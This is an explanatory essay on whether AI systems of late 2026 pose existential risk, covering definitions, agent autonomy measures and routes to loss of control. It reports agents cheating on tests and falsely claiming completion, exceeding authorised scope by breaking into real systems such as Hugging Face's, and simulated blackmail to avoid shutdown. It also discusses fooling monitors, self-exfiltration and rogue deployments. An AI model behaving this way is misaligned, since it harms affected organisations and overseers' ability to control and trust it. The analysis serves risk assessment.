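# Do present AI systems pose an existential risk, and what precautions are justified now?

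## What does it mean to say that a present AI system poses an existential risk?

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. Since the early 2000s, philosophers and computer scientists have debated whether artificial intelligence poses such a risk, as nuclear war and engineered pandemics do. For most of that time, the debate concerned machines that nobody had built. By late 2026, AI models write software and carry out long tasks with little supervision, and people now ask the question about existing systems. They ask whether these systems could cause an existential catastrophe, and which laws and safeguards make sense while the systems improve, even if they could not. Writers use "existential", "poses" and "system" in different ways, so these words need definitions before evidence can help answer either question.

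### Existential risk and global catastrophe

The standard definition comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002), which classifies dangers by how many people they affect and how badly. Victims can recover from or cope with an "endurable" harm, while a "terminal" one kills or permanently cripples them. An existential risk is both global and terminal, meaning that the bad outcome would annihilate intelligent life originating on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". A genocide is terminal but local, so it falls outside the definition. Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) extends the scale over time, so that an existential catastrophe must blight all or almost all future generations. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord defines an existential catastrophe more briefly as the destruction of humanity's long-term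 potential. Besides extinction, he includes an inescapable dystopia and a collapse of civilisation, provided that civilisation never recovers.

A global catastrophe is harm on a worldwide scale from which humanity could still recover. Derek Parfit, another philosopher, compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. If the survivors of the smaller war rebuilt, it would be a global catastrophe, the worst in history, while the larger war would be existential. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was far greater than the difference between the smaller war and peace, because Earth may stay habitable for another billion years and the larger war would deprive humanity of all that time. Whether humanity could recover is a better test than the numerical threshold some writers prefer. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) calls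 a risk catastrophic once it affects about 10% of the world's population, but one of its own examples, the 1918 influenza, killed 50 to 100 million people, perhaps 3 to 6% of those then alive.

Some details of the definition are contested. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Hilary Greaves asks whether an event should count as existential because of what actually follows it or because of what one could expect at the time. Suppose a war leaves humanity a one-in-a-hundred chance of rebuilding, and humanity then rebuilds. The war was an existential catastrophe if judged by expected value at the time, since nearly all the expected value of the future had been lost, but not if judged by the outcome.

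What counts as an existential risk from AI also depends on whose future is at stake. If AI systems displaced people and built a flourishing civilisation of their own, intelligent life from Earth would have survived, and Bostrom's wording would not automatically count the change as a catastrophe. Even Ord declines to exclude successors to *Homo sapiens*, in a passage quoted in Convergence Analysis' *are existential risks just about humanity*. Most writing on AI nonetheless takes the human point of view, as the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh deliberately does in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024).

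Kasirzadeh lists four senses of "risk": an unwanted event, the cause of that event, its probability, and its probability multiplied by its severity. Someone who calls an AI system a risk usually means that it could cause an unwanted event, which leaves open how probable that event is. The probability depends on what people know. Before the first atomic bomb test, some of the bomb's builders worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. It could not have done so, but nobody was sure at the time, so Bostrom counts the test as the first man-made existential risk.

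A reassuring analysis can also be wrong. Write X for the catastrophe and A for the analysis that found it unlikely:

P(X) = P(X | A sound) × P(A sound) + P(X | A flawed) × P(A flawed)

Suppose a safety review puts the chance of disaster at one in a million, but there is a 1% chance that the review contains a serious flaw, and the chance of disaster given such a flaw is one in a thousand. The possibility of a flaw then adds a risk of one in 100,000, ten times the figure in the review. Bostrom argues that when the stated probability is tiny, this kind of error often accounts for most of the risk. The argument's obvious weakness is that nobody has a good estimate of the chance of disaster given a flawed review, so a pessimist can make almost any risk look large by picking a high one. But the argument does show why a finding that a system is harmless can be no more reliable than the tests behind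 it.

### Three readings of "poses"

The statement that a present AI system poses an existential risk may mean any of three things. On the direct reading, the system itself could cause the catastrophe, because AI agents pursuing goals nobody intended would gain enough power to kill or permanently subdue humanity. On the misuse reading, people would cause the catastrophe using an ability they would lack without the system, which might, for example, help them design a pathogen. On the contributory reading, the system's effects on the world make some later catastrophe more likely, even though the system neither takes over nor supplies a weapon.

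The contributory reading, the least familiar of these, treats AI as a risk factor for other dangers, much as smoking is a risk factor for several diseases. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022) proposes that already documented effects of AI raise the odds of dangers such as nuclear war, chiefly by shifting power and damaging information security. The argument does not depend on a future leap in AI's abilities. Kasirzadeh's related "accumulative" hypothesis is that many smaller disruptions wear down society's resilience until an ordinary shock causes a collapse.

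An arms-control specialist might think that no existing AI model could defeat even one determined government, but that AI-enabled fabricated recordings and intrusions into military networks have made it harder for nuclear-armed states to trust what they see in a crisis. She might estimate that this has raised the chance of an unrecoverable nuclear war in the next decade from 1.0% to 1.1%. She could consistently say both that today's AI will not destroy humanity and that it has added a tenth of a percentage point to the risk of humanity's destruction. If a survey asked her only whether present AI "poses an existential risk", researchers would learn very little about her views from her answer.

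Her numbers matter, though. Showing that a causal path runs from AI to catastrophe doesn't establish much, since one could draw such a path for radio or commercial aviation. The contributory reading is interesting only if we have some idea of how large the effect is. On the direct reading, the outcome would be total, and the dispute is over whether the path exists at all. Evidence for the misuse reading has to show what a person can do with the system that they could not do with a search engine and a textbook.

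### From language model to agent

Most present systems are built around a language model, a neural network that takes in text and outputs a probability for each possible next fragment. The network is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers. Developers first adjust these numbers so that the network predicts a very large body of text well, then adjust them further to favour helpful answers and correct solutions. Each run yields one fragment, which is added to the input for the next run, and repeating this produces an essay or a computer program. If nothing else is attached to the model, it affects the world only through whoever reads its output.

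Ordinary software turns such a model into an agent by running it in a loop. The software gives the model a goal and a list of tools, such as a web browser, a command line or an email account. The model outputs a request, say to run a test on a piece of code. The software runs the test, adds the result to the input and calls the model again, repeating the process until the model outputs a signal that the task is done or a limit is reached. Because a model can take in only so much text at once, the software also saves notes to files, which serve as memory over hours or days. Each turn of the loop is much like answering a question, but over hundreds of turns the agent can work around obstacles, its early mistakes can shape its later actions, and no person approves each step.

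People can quickly turn a model with no autonomy of its own into a system that acts. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024) point out in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* that people soon adapted OpenAI's GPT-4, which was such a model, to browse the web, design and run chemistry experiments, and operate software tools, including other AI models. The same model poses different risks in a chat window than it does running in a loop with an administrator's password. An assessment therefore has to cover the model along with its tools and permissions.

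An assessment of present AI systems also has to cover models that the public never sees. Companies test and use models before releasing them, and some are never released, so the most capable model at a given moment may be an internal one. Models that are still being tested also matter because they can act outside the test environment. Between May and July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing in an isolated software environment found ways to communicate with one another, gained access to the internet and broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face.

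That case also shows why a "system" may be a group of agents. Agents can divide a task, check each other's work and share what they find, so a group can do more than one agent could alone.

### Why autonomy matters

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Joseph Carlsmith's 2021 report for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, gives the standard account of how an AI system could be dangerous on the direct reading. Carlsmith contrasts such a system with radioactive contamination, which is hard to clean up but does not resist. A capable agent whose goals required it to keep its power would work against the people who wanted to stop it. A faulty system without this tendency can do harm only up to the limit of the power it already has, and people have a good chance of noticing the fault and shutting the system down before the harm reaches an existential scale.

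Carlsmith sets three conditions a system must meet to be dangerous in this way. The first is advanced capability, meaning that the system outperforms the best humans at some set of tasks that bring real power in today's world, such as scientific research, engineering, hacking, persuasion, or military and political strategy. It does not have to match people at everything, and it may consist of many smaller systems.

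The next condition is agentic planning, which means that the system makes and executes plans toward an objective, using a model of the world. A language model that writes an excellent business plan on request does not meet this condition if it is not itself pursuing an objective that the plan serves. A system made of many interacting parts can meet the condition even if none of the parts plans by itself.

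Strategic awareness, the last of the three, means that the system's model of the world represents, about as well as a person could, the effects of gaining or losing power, such as the effects of having more computing power or of humans trying to switch the system off. AlphaGo, the program that mastered the board game Go, plans in Carlsmith's sense, but its model of the world covers only the game.

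In 2021 Carlsmith thought that existing systems lacked agentic planning, strategic awareness or both. That judgment can't be assumed to hold in 2026, because the loop of tools and memory is meant to supply the planning. Meeting all three conditions would still not by itself make a system an existential threat. Carlsmith considered them closer to necessary than sufficient, and his argument adds several further claims: developers will have strong incentives to build such systems, safe ones will be much harder to build than unsafe but attractive ones, some of the unsafe ones will seek power, and the problem will grow until humanity has permanently lost control. Carlsmith put the chance of all this happening by 2070 at about 5%, and in May 2022 raised it to more than 10%.

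Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, treat power-seeking as one of two influential arguments for catastrophic risk from AI. The argument relies on instrumental convergence, which is roughly the claim that power helps with almost any goal, so agents with very different goals will pursue it. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects that defenders have shown only that power would be useful for many goals, not that many agents would pursue it, let alone to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. For example, Thorstad could use more money but would not rob a bank, even if he were guaranteed to get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law.

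The logical point is good, but Thorstad's evidence about actual models is thinner. When OpenAI's GPT-4o was asked to suppose that it was a superintelligent computer with the sole aim of curing cancer quickly, it rejected the idea of giving every living person tumours to speed up the research, and gave sensible moral reasons. An answer to a hypothetical question shows what a model can write about morality, but the worry is about what an agent does hundreds of steps into a task, when a restriction keeps it from reaching its goal.

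Carlsmith's conditions and Thorstad's objection have little bearing on the misuse reading, in which a human supplies the planning, strategic awareness and bad intentions, and needs only capability from the AI system.

### How the question arose

Alan Turing suggested in 1951 that thinking machines would eventually take control, and Bostrom later included a badly programmed superintelligence in a list of ways the world could end. The subject stayed fairly specialised until 2023. On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published the Statement on AI Risk, a single sentence that called preventing human extinction from AI "a global priority" alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. The hundreds of signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most-cited computer scientists, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

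The one-sentence statement could win broad agreement partly because it did not specify which systems posed the risk, how soon, or by what route. Critics, including some at Human Rights Watch, replied that scientists should address the known harms of AI before speculative ones. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru objected to warnings about AI agency from people who had invested billions in the companies building AI. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, had said on the day of the statement's release that societies can manage several risks at once.

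Hinton and Bengio were more exact in a paper they wrote with about two dozen others, which circulated in 2023 and appeared in *Science* in May 2024. They wrote that AI systems at that time had "limited autonomy" and that companies were working to change this. They feared an irreversible loss of control from later systems, and wanted governments to prepare before those systems arrived. Some people inside the companies still distinguish between existing and future systems in this way. After a colleague resigned in protest in September 2026, Evan Hubinger, a leading safety researcher at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within ten years at more than 10%, but described the risk from existing models as low.

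## How autonomous are the AI systems of late 2026?

Hinton and Bengio's phrase "limited autonomy" fitted the AI systems of 2023, most of which answered one question at a time, but it fits those of late 2026 less well. An AI agent can now write software without help that would take an expert days or weeks, but it can still judge poorly whether that software was worth writing. How autonomous such an agent seems depends on which part of autonomy one considers.

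### The parts of autonomy

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, rate AI agents from 0 to 5 on four scales: autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality. Autonomy here means only independence from direction, and its levels are adapted from those for self-driving cars. A level 0 system can act only as its user dictates, a level 3 system does most of its work alone but relies on a person for critical decisions, and a level 5 system needs no oversight. Efficacy is an agent's effect on the world. It depends on both how much the agent can change its surroundings and how much those surroundings matter, so a program that dominates a simulated game still scores low. Goal complexity rises from pursuing one aim directly, to breaking a goal into many parts and balancing them, to generating goals itself. Generality is the range of tasks an agent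 can do.

In a 2025 rating, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools scored 3 for independence, 3 for effect, 4 for goal complexity and 3 for generality. A Waymo driverless taxi scored 4, 4, 4 and 2. The taxi was rated more autonomous, but people don't fear that driverless taxis will take over the world, because they can only drive. Independence becomes worrying when a system can also do many other things.

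The scheme's categories for an agent's surroundings fit software agents awkwardly. They are simulated, physical and "mediated", where a person must act on the agent's output before anything happens. An agent with an administrator's password to a hospital's computers belongs in none of them, since it could do lasting damage without touching a physical object or going through a person. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (Khoo, Foo and Lee, 2025) instead lists what an agent's tools allow it to do, such as making payments, changing a computer system's settings or publishing official statements that no person has checked.

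The scheme also has no separate scale for persistence over time. Boddy and Joseph (2025), in *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents*, define "goal persistence" as how far a system keeps pursuing a goal by changing its approach when the first attempt fails. They treat it as separate from intelligence, which seems right, since a very intelligent agent might still give up at the first obstacle. They hope to measure persistence from a model's internal activity, but had not tested the method when they proposed it.

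A system's rating on any of these scales depends partly on the software around the model. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a test in which OpenAI's model had to work out the rules of unfamiliar, game-like environments. The model scored 62.7% when the software let it carry forward only the notes it saved, and 99.9% when the software preserved its earlier reasoning from one step to the next. A tester who used only the weaker set-up would have badly underestimated what the model could do without human help.

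### How METR measures a time horizon

The best-known measure of what agents can do without help is the time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long they take skilled humans. METR, an American non-profit that tests AI models, devised the measure and explains it in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

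METR first collects tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, each with a result that a computer can score. It pays professionals with an average of about five years' experience to do most of the tasks as fast as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts as the length of the task. For the rest, it relies on estimates or on times from quality checks. It then connects a model to tools and runs it six times on every task. Models usually succeed at short tasks and fail at long ones, so METR fits an S-shaped curve to the results:

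P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

Here P(t) is the chance that the model completes a task that takes a person time t, and k sets how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. A model with an h of four hours and a k of 1 has a 20% chance on a 16-hour task and an 80% chance on a one-hour task, so its 80% time horizon is one hour.

The four hours in a four-hour horizon are the time a person would need, and agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete. The agent's even odds are an average across tasks of that length, and its odds on individual tasks can differ widely. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, and among tasks of roughly that length it always solved about a third and never solved another third. The human testers are also new to each task, so METR is comparing the agent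 with a new freelancer, who would be slower than an employee who knows the project.

In practice, people often give agents less autonomy than tests do. METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025, could handle tasks requiring nearly five hours of human work. A study of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, quoted on the website Ftrain, found that only about one turn in a thousand lasted longer than 42 minutes. The gap is smaller than it looks, because an agent may do several hours of human work in 42 minutes. But the median turn was much shorter, so a person usually had an early chance to step in.

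### Why the test no longer measures the best models

The curve is less reliable when a model solves nearly every task, because the point where its success rate would drop to 50% then lies beyond most of the tasks, and a few results determine where the curve goes. In January, METR (2026) enlarged its set to 228 tasks, but only 31 of them take people eight hours or more. The newsletter Understanding AI noted that Claude Opus 4.6, released soon afterwards, solved some of the hardest tasks, which made it difficult to put an upper limit on the model's ability. In May, when METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, it warned that values above 16 hours were unreliable.

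Cheating made matters worse. METR counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test or uses a method that the task forbids. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run with the same basic software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The result depends almost entirely on what one does with such runs:

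| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | none given |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement. It thought GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models at software and research, judging from other test scores and the long-term trend.

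METR has since added harder tasks, including much longer and more open-ended work. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published in November, gives results from the enlarged set. GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which cites the news site The Information.

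That figure is highly uncertain. It depends on uncertain measures of how long tasks take humans, and ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, calculates that a systematic error in these times could move a model's horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. It also depends on choices in the analysis. In March, METR (2026) reported that correcting one modelling mistake had cut the horizons of recent models by up to 20%. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for AI models than two-minute tasks, while beyond 30 minutes difficulty rises steadily with length. A tenfold increase in horizon from 30 minutes to five hours is therefore a much larger improvement than one from three minutes to 30.

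A bigger doubt is whether tidy tasks resemble real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares METR-style horizons with data from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. At an 80% success rate, the METR-style horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Some of that gap may come from Naam's method, since the METR-style horizons are extrapolated from other benchmark scores, not measured by METR. But METR's own research also found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when someone judges the work as a whole and not just whether it passes an automatic check. The working-week figure is best read as applying to self-contained software tasks, and the equivalent for typical office work is probably far shorter.

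### Projects that take people days or weeks

METR's *Progress Report* (2026) found that where progress is easy to check, AI agents working alone complete software projects that would take experts days or weeks. The report covers March to June and draws on access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. In one of METR's tests, an agent must recreate a complex program in a different programming language without seeing the original code. Agents can complete versions of this task that would take a person weeks.

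Agents on such projects have advantages that most workers lack. They can easily check whether the new program does what the old one did, so they are likely to discover their mistakes, though a mistake may still waste time. Nobody has to decide whether the program is worth recreating. METR's findings are therefore strong evidence that agents can complete a long project when someone else has set the goal, but we can infer little from them about how well agents would do without a way to check their work.

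### Where agents still fail

Even a small error rate can make an agent likely to fail at a long task. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time and cannot repair errors will complete a 100-step task only 37% of the time. If it notices and repairs nine errors in ten, its success rate rises to about 90%. Recovering from errors therefore matters at least as much as avoiding them. In February, the *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), listed recovery from basic errors in longer workflows among the things that leading systems had difficulty with. GPT-6 Astra can finish week-long tasks, which suggests that agents have since improved at this, at least when a failed test alerts them to the mistake.

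Judgement has improved less. For its November update, METR asked models to design new tests of AI ability, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in *MIT Technology Review*, gives a plausible reason. Much of the recent progress comes from reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts. It works well in mathematics and coding, where a computer can check for success, and much less well for tasks such as choosing a research direction, where success may take months to appear and people may disagree about it. METR's spring report had already found agents weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and anticipating an adversary, all of which an agent would need in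 order to keep power against human resistance.

When agents cannot do a task as asked, they also sometimes falsely report that they have done it, or break the rules to finish it. METR found in the spring that agents did this routinely on hard tasks. The rate can differ greatly between models. OpenAI reports that in a test of difficult or impossible tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards it has in normal use, went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time, while GPT-6 Astra never did.

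So developers can apparently reduce this behaviour a lot within months. But METR, writing about GPT-5.6 Sol before GPT-6 Astra came out, said it might become more worried if later models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection. A low score is still more reassuring than a high one, but it is less reassuring if the model can tell that it is being tested.

Cheating is a failure of reliability, but it is also evidence of persistence in Boddy and Joseph's sense, because an agent that gave up when the permitted method failed would never cheat.

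### Do AI agents have goals of their own?

One could accept all of this evidence and still deny that AI agents are autonomous in the sense that matters, because they have no goals of their own. Computer scientists disagree about whether an autonomous agent needs its own goals. In a 1997 definition quoted by Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, Stan Franklin and Art Graesser required an autonomous agent to pursue "its own agenda". Two years later, Michael Wooldridge required only that an agent act autonomously to meet its "design objectives", which somebody else sets.

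Philosophers differ over what having a goal requires. On the intentional view, which Donald Davidson defended, an agent acts on mental states such as beliefs and desires. Someone reaches for a cup because she wants coffee and believes the cup contains some. Harry Frankfurt and others add a higher kind of agency, found in beings that can reflect on their own desires and try to change them. On either view, it is easy to argue that AI systems have no goals of their own. The user types in the goal, and the same network will pursue a different one if the user types that instead. The desire seems to be the user's, and when a model writes that it wants something, it may only be imitating what people write.

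Cheating makes the sceptic's case harder to defend. Nobody told GPT-5.6 Sol to extract the hidden answer, and the task's rules did not allow it, so the user's instructions can't explain what it did. Training must have given the model some tendency to reach a passing score by whatever means work. Whether to call that tendency a goal or a habit is partly a matter of taste.

The risk from an AI system depends little on whether it wants anything. AlphaGo can beat its opponents even if it wants nothing. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel accordingly count a system as an agent whether or not it has mental states like a person's. Osogami (2025), in *AI Agents Should be Regulated*, goes further and would regulate agents by how many actions they take in a row without human involvement, regardless of their internal workings. If experience shows that sequences of up to T − 1 actions carry very little risk, regulators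 could allow T. An inspector could apply this rule without deciding whether the system has a mind, but the rule counts deleting a database and correcting a spelling mistake as one action each.

But past behaviour alone is not enough to assess the risk, because nobody has observed the dangerous cases. Two agents that cheat equally often in tests could still respond differently if their operators decided to switch them off halfway through a task. Agent A might have learned some tricks that work on programming tasks, while agent B pursues high scores in general, by any means available. Agent A would have no trick for avoiding shutdown, but agent B might try to prevent it, since it would end the chance of a high score.

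Researchers therefore need to know how general and how stable an agent's tendencies are. Boddy and Joseph call this stability "preference rigidity", meaning how consistently a system keeps the same preferences from one task to the next. Researchers can study it without settling whether a machine really wants anything, but they have to test the system in many kinds of situations and ideally examine the inside of the model as well.

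### What is left of the premise

On Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale, the best agents now seem to belong at level 4 for computer work whose results a computer can check. This means they can do all of the work alone in the right circumstances, with a person ready to step in if something goes wrong. The claim that present systems have little independence is therefore out of date for such work. For work that depends on judgement, level 3 is still about right, but every AI-designed test in METR's update failed, which suggests that even level 3 may be too high for some research.

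The main limit on these systems' effect on the world is the permissions people give them. Permissions are a weaker limit than lack of ability. A company can remove them in an afternoon, and agents can exceed them, as the agents that broke into Hugging Face's systems did when they went well beyond what anyone had permitted.

The premise is best supported on persistence. Agents keep working at a task through many obstacles, but there is little sign that they carry aims of their own from one task to the next. When METR reviewed the evidence in spring 2026, it knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had taken egregious action to gain long-term power. In the cases of overreach it did find, agents were trying to complete their current task or to appear to have completed it. This is somewhat reassuring, but the review predates GPT-6 Astra, and an agent that was good at hiding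 an aim of gaining power would have left the same evidence.

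## Could present systems escape human control and stay out of it?

Loss of control means that people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an AI system. In the severe cases that Bengio and colleagues consider in the *International AI Safety Report*, regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. An AI agent that breaks a rule to finish its task has misbehaved, but people can usually still switch it off. The best agents of 2026 sometimes act without permission, and they could plausibly start a small unauthorized operation inside an AI company. Nobody has shown that they could survive a serious attempt to shut them down, but the broadest outside assessment of this is about nine months old.

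### From a misbehaving agent to a catastrophe

A misbehaving agent would have to do five things to cause an existential catastrophe. It would have to start acting without permission, go unnoticed long enough to establish itself, and get the money and computing power to grow. Once people discovered it, it would have to withstand a determined effort to stop it. It would also have to do irreversible harm.

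Some routes skip several of these steps. In 2025 Anthropic listed nine ways sabotage by an AI model could set up a later catastrophe, and METR summarised them in a review. In two of them, which follow the steps fairly closely, a model copies itself out of the company and operates alone, or keeps a rogue deployment going inside the company. In others, a model plants a hidden weakness in code to help a later misaligned model, or corrupts the training data of its successors. A model that did either would not need money or even need to survive, as long as nobody noticed the damage.

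People might also help a system escape human control. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), in the *Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, warn that someone could cause a loss of control by deliberately releasing a highly autonomous agent, which would have its maker's permission to operate from the start.

### Why multiplying the steps can mislead

Let p₁ to p₅ be the chances of the five steps, each on the assumption that all the earlier ones have happened. The chance of a catastrophe by this route is then

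P = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄ × p₅

The figures below are invented, and show only how the multiplication works.

| Step | Chance, given the earlier steps | Chance of getting this far |
|---|---|---|
| Act without permission | 90% | 90% |
| Go unnoticed long enough | 30% | 27% |
| Gain money and computing power | 20% | 5.4% |
| Withstand a determined response | 5% | 0.27% |
| Do irreversible harm | 10% | 0.027% |

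The result is about one in 3,700, even though the agent almost certainly takes the first step. Doubling each of the last four chances would make the result 16 times as large, so modest disagreements about the steps can lead to very different overall estimates.

An agent that completes the early steps of an escape is more likely than a typical agent to complete the later ones, so estimating each step separately for a typical agent and multiplying the results can understate the overall risk. An agent that has gone unnoticed for weeks is probably unusually good at deception, or else the company's safeguards are worse than anyone thought. Either would make the later steps easier too.

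Suppose there is a 90% chance that agents are as limited as tests suggest, in which case each of the last four steps has a 10% chance of success. There is a 10% chance that agents are far more capable than the tests suggest, in which case each step has an 80% chance. The average chance per step is 17%, and multiplying that average across four steps gives about one in 1,200. The correct method is to multiply the steps within each case and then average the results, which gives about 4%, roughly 50 times higher. Almost all the danger comes from the case in which the tests are wrong, because every step is then likely to succeed. Bostrom makes a similar argument about flawed safety reviews.

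The steps can also conflict. An agent would have to expand to resist people, but a larger operation uses more computing power and leaves more traces, so it is harder to hide.

Finally, there may be many attempts, which can raise the overall risk even if each is very unlikely to end in disaster. If each run of an agent had a one-in-a-million chance of disaster, a million independent runs would give a 63% chance of at least one disaster. But copies of the same model facing the same safeguards will tend to succeed or fail together, and people can learn from the failures they notice, so neither figure is a good guide to the overall risk.

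### Acting without permission

Plenty of evidence shows that agents act without permission. Besides the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face's systems, Anthropic's models have entered real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four such cases. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the real internet. If a model attacks a real company because it believes the target is simulated, the attack tells us less about its motives than if it had known the target was real.

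A test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, is harder to dismiss. The institute asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, and deliberately gave it internet access. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), in nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the scope of the test in ways that affected real people and organisations. We should expect a much lower rate in ordinary use, because the task was to hack and the model was running without the cybersecurity safeguards that Anthropic puts on its generally released models.

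Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blames these incidents on weak operational security and two faults in the company's models. One is motivated reasoning, which roughly means finding excuses to believe whatever allows the work to continue. The other is a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Neither fault amounts to seeking power. An agent that will do almost anything to finish a task has little reason to carry on once the task is over. That is somewhat reassuring, but less so for open-ended tasks, because an agent whose job is to keep a service running indefinitely would always have a reason to avoid being switched off.

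Models have behaved worse in simulations. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues describe agents that secretly changed code, helped users commit fraud and mislabelled transcripts to influence what happened later. In experiments the year before, models had blackmailed a user to avoid being shut down. METR gave such staged demonstrations little weight when assessing models' motives. That seems reasonable, because researchers can keep adjusting a scenario until a model misbehaves, and a model may treat an implausible scenario as fiction. The demonstrations do show that a model can behave this way, but not how often it would in real work.

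Severe cases outside simulations seem to be rare. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that this search flagged. The review found the same four incidents and no others that were similar or worse. The result deserves some caution because Claude was judging the behaviour of Claude models. Even a very rare fault will occur occasionally if companies run agents hundreds of millions of times.

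### Going unnoticed

One of the four incidents took place in January 2026, during a test of an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, but Anthropic discovered it only in August. Its first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, had missed the records of that test. The agent presumably stopped when the test did, and Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in any of the four cases. But if a company can miss an incident like this, it could also miss one that an agent was trying to hide.

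Companies rely on monitors, programs that check what agents do and write, and flag anything suspicious. METR found that these monitors had caught many instances of harmful behaviour but varied in quality. One of its researchers spent weeks inside Anthropic playing a misbehaving model, and disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort.

However, the researcher had an important advantage over a real model. The monitors could not see the researcher's notes and brainstorming, which would have given the researcher away almost immediately. The most advanced models of the time had to write out their reasoning to solve hard problems, so a monitor could read their plans. METR therefore thought it would be very hard for these models to disable or fool the monitors.

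That reassurance holds only while models need to reason in readable text and that text reflects what they will do. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

### Gaining money and computing power

To leave the company that made it, a model would need a copy of its own weights (the numbers set during training), computers powerful enough to run them and a way to pay for those computers. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio et al.) describes one laboratory study in which a model copied what researchers had presented as its own code and weights to new servers. But as of February 2026, models could not reliably complete other important steps, such as passing the identity checks that cloud computing companies require.

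The Singapore Consensus cites Conway and Moltbook, two projects involving autonomous agents, as evidence that existing agents can earn money through cryptocurrency transfers to keep themselves running. Bengio and colleagues write that scientists have credible fears of AI systems becoming something like an invasive species in cyberspace.

To stay out of human control, agents would have to earn more than they cost. Suppose a copy of an agent costs $200 a day to run. If it earns $150 a day, it will stop running once its savings are gone. If it earns $250 a day and a new copy costs $1,000 to set up, each copy can pay for another after 20 days, so the population doubles every 20 days. Growth would slow as the copies competed for the same work, and people might seize their accounts. But a small change in earnings can determine whether agents die out or spread, so their low earnings today are only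 mildly reassuring.

An agent that stayed inside an AI company could avoid most of these problems, because the company already has the weights and the computers. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), by the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, argues that testing only the final version of a model is not enough, partly because some of the most severe loss-of-control risks may arise during internal use, often long before release.

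### METR's assessment of rogue deployments

The most direct evidence on whether agents could withstand a determined response comes from METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw text of the models' reasoning, and shared non-public information about the models' capabilities and how the companies used and monitored them. METR assessed each company as a whole because the danger from a model depends partly on how the company monitors it.

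METR grouped its evidence into means (the harmful actions agents could take), motive (whether they might attempt them) and opportunity (whether an attempt could succeed despite the safeguards). It then asked whether agents could start a rogue deployment, meaning a group of agents that operates on its own without people knowing about it or allowing it. It also asked how well such a group could hold out against the company's security and monitoring.

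METR concluded that the companies' internal agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments. This is a judgement about what the agents could have done, not what they did. The agents could not have hidden a sizeable deployment from an active investigation, or kept one going if the company made shutting it down a high priority. METR expected more robust deployments to become substantially more plausible in the following months.

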